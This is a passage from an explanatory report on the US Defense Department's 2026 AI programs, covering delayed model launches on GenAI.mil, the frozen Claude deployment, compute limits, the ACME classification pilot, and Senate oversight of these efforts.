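### Late arrivals and a frozen model

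Hegseth said on January 12 that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil that month, but it arrived on August 31, together with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had expected to launch there in early July. Until then, Google's Gemini was the only frontier model on the portal, although officials had said in December 2025 that the others would soon follow.

The delay broke a promise but did not necessarily breach the 30-day rule. If the August launch included a version of Grok released three weeks earlier, the Department could have met the rule even though the launch was seven months late. To judge the Department's record, outsiders would need to know which version each network runs and when it was installed.

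Classified access is harder to follow because GenAI.mil isn't the only way to reach a model. In September the website of the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office described the portal as offering models at IL5 "and above". But Mazol said that month that the Department was "going to" put frontier models on secret and top secret networks and in special access programs (the most tightly restricted secrets). Some users on classified networks already had them through Maven.

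Other classified users were left with an old version of Claude. In March the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the Senate that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran. In May Senator Mark Kelly asked Michael how the Department could let troops at war use a supposed supply-chain risk. Michael replied that the Department had stopped all updates from Anthropic when it made the designation. He said the cloud provider had also blocked access to the code, so nobody could change Claude during a battle.

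That answered the question about tampering, but it also meant that troops were fighting with a model that Anthropic could not improve. In September, Michael estimated that the move to other suppliers was about 90 percent complete, and he expected to finish it by the end of the month, according to Vincent. If the remaining 10 percent still ran on Claude, it used a version about six months old, and Hegseth had said the Department must not use models that old.

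Michael didn't say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks. In May the military services had seemed much further from finishing. The Army's witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his service was still working out where it used Claude. The Navy's witness couldn't confirm whether it used Claude on classified systems, and the Air Force was still identifying where it used Claude. None of them could say what removing Claude would cost. The services may have moved quickly over the summer, or much of the 90 percent may come from Maven, which had switched months before September.

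The break also exposed a conflict within the strategy between getting the best models and insisting on an "any lawful use" clause. At the hearing, Senators Elissa Slotkin and Gary Peters worried that the Department was giving up Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual abilities in cyber operations. Michael answered that OpenAI might have a better cyber model within a month. He may well have been right, but the Department has to give up one of these goals whenever the best model comes from a company that rejects the clause.

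### Projects, data and computing power

GenAI.mil easily met the July 9 deadline for demonstrations, since it had more than a million users by then. Swarm Forge and Agent Network also had progress to show. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists AeroVironment, Anduril and Lockheed Martin among the companies chosen for the second drone event. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports the launch of Agent Network on June 26, two weeks before the deadline.

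Hegseth wanted each project's future users to operate the system, so a launch alone isn't quite what he ordered. Swarm Forge probably met that standard through its work with Special Operations Command, which the CDAO says produced trained drone operators. It isn't clear whether Agent Network met it.

The other four projects are harder to judge. In September the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office described all seven on its website in almost the same words as Hegseth's memorandum and gave no results. Secrecy could explain the omission for the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, but it is a weaker explanation for Enterprise Agents, which deals with office work.

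The website also named a director for the War Data Platform, who was in charge of making the Department's data easier to reach. But in October, according to Lawrence, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that faulty classification procedures were still "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Incorrect classification markings could keep engineers from using the records even if every office had delivered its catalog on time.

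The Department was also short of computing power. In May, Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the 2027 budget would contain a big request for compute, which the Department needed to build an "AI arsenal". He assured Senator Jack Reed that the White House budget office would include the request. He also wanted a separate increase of about $1 billion for research and development.

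Four months later, Stanley said that the spread of AI into every product "scares me, mainly because of capacity", Harper reported. He was mostly concerned about the capacity needed for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. If half a million power users each send 20 requests a day, the Department's suppliers have to process 10 million a day. Stanley wants the Department to choose the right size of model for each job, so that a travel form doesn't take up a frontier model's capacity.

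The chip shortage could affect the training plan in opposite ways. Training frontier models would compete for scarce chips with the people already using them. But a small model fine-tuned for one task can take much less computing power to run than a large general one, so the shortage also gives the Department a reason to train more small models, many of which wouldn't need classified data.

### An AI system for classifying secrets

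Feinberg made his complaint about trapped data in an October 5 memorandum, in which he ordered a pilot program that uses AI to help manage classified information. The Department will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. Feinberg wanted a small deployment within six months, so in early December the Department still had about four months left.

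ACME deals with original classification decisions, in which an official decides for the first time that information is secret. Several hundred officials can make these decisions. In an August notice to companies, the Air Force said the officials were using outdated programs, which led to many errors and frequent over-classification. It also mentioned a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Department's original classification decisions.

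Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that over-classification is a real problem and that automation could help. He said allies often need information quickly and a slow review can keep it from them. But an AI system could make mistakes faster than people. If the Department later used ACME on the paper backlog and ACME misjudged one page in a thousand, 140,000 pages would have the wrong marking.

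Wallin also worries about aggregation, in which an adversary works out a secret by combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own. One released document might list a unit's fuel deliveries and another its training dates. Together they could reveal when the unit is preparing to move. A person or program that reviews one page at a time can easily miss this.

The pilot doesn't require anyone to train a model on classified data. The Department did not immediately answer when reporters asked which AI models ACME would use. Better markings would still help anyone who wanted to train a model later, since engineers need to know each record's classification level before selecting it for training. A marking error would matter more if the record were used for training, because correcting the marking wouldn't undo the training.

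### Had training on classified data begun?

The Pentagon had probably not begun training frontier models on classified data by December 2026. When O'Donnell reported the plan in March, the Pentagon wanted to try training on unclassified material first, and there was no public sign that it had since moved beyond that stage.

Officials' later statements were mostly about deployment. In May, Michael said the new agreements would let companies "deploy their capabilities directly onto the Department's classified networks", and Mazol's remarks in September were also about making models available. Michael came closest to describing more than deployment when he told senators that the Department and American AI companies should develop "unique capabilities" in physics, aerodynamics and materials science to improve weapons. Secret test results would be useful for that work, but he didn't mention them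 or say how the companies would develop these capabilities.

The subheading of Vincent's September article refers to "military-tuned frontier AI models", which could suggest training on classified data, but the article doesn't explain the tuning. A supplier can adapt a model to the military without classified training data by changing its standing instructions, connecting it to approved documents or training it to refuse fewer military requests.

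ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, is approved only for unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use that data to train models. The Department calls it "tailored to warfighter needs", which doesn't necessarily mean it had special training. Vincent writes that staff can use it to generate "reliable models for repeatable workflows", such as filling out travel forms. These "models" are almost certainly custom GPTs, which leave the underlying model's weights unchanged.

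According to The Intercept, the tools now on classified networks grew out of prototypes that companies built under the 2025 agreements, but the contracts don't show what data went into them. The most relevant passage, on OpenAI's "Mission Models", is still blacked out in the copy of the February agreement that The Intercept received.

Secrecy limits how much we can conclude from the lack of news. The Department could pay for training through a classified program, and from the outside a data center used for training looks much like one that only runs models. Officials sometimes talk to reporters, as one did in March, so a large program involving several companies would probably be hard to hide for long, though a small trial in one facility would be much easier to hide.

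### What did Congress ask?

According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, none of the senators who questioned Michael in May asked him directly about the training plan, though it had been in the news for two months. They also didn't ask about the data catalogs or the Barrier Removal Board. Slotkin mentioned an earlier closed briefing on the "classified AI race" with China, so members may have discussed training in private.

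They were more interested in autonomous weapons and Anthropic. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who led the hearing, supports the Department's push for AI but said policy was probably lagging behind. She cited a request to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year. She also said the Department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, was never designed for. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

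Slotkin, the senior Democrat, had introduced a bill to keep a person involved in life-and-death decisions, including any launch of nuclear weapons, and to ban the use of AI for domestic surveillance. She argued that Congress, not a private company, should set such limits, as it had for nuclear technology. Before the committee wrote its version of the 2027 defense authorization, the annual law that sets military policy, she also asked the military services how much removing Claude would cost. Congress had not finished that law by early December, so its AI provisions did not yet bind the Department.

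*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's guide for program managers, discusses Hegseth's memorandum alongside binding requirements in the 2026 defense authorization, which the Barrier Removal Board can't waive. A manager who wants to move quickly therefore has to work out which rules the board can waive and which only Congress can change.

The hearing also showed how little some senators could see of the Department's AI contracts. Michael said that Anthropic's existing contract prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, among other things. Peters, who sits on the committee that oversees the military, replied that he hadn't seen those limits in public and asked to read the contract. Michael cited nondisclosure agreements but promised to get it to him if the Department's lawyers agreed. This was an ordinary supply contract, and the terms for training on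 secret archives would probably be even harder to obtain.

The only finding anyone cited in the discussion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was about biomanufacturing, so the senators relied largely on Michael's own account of his AI programs. An auditor could test some of that account fairly easily, for example by checking how many of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users had used it again in the past month and whether a sample of their work was accurate.

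The Department's written reports to Congress are another source of information, but according to Hale, officials boasted in June of using GenAI.mil to write them. A senator relying on such a report would want to know who had checked it.
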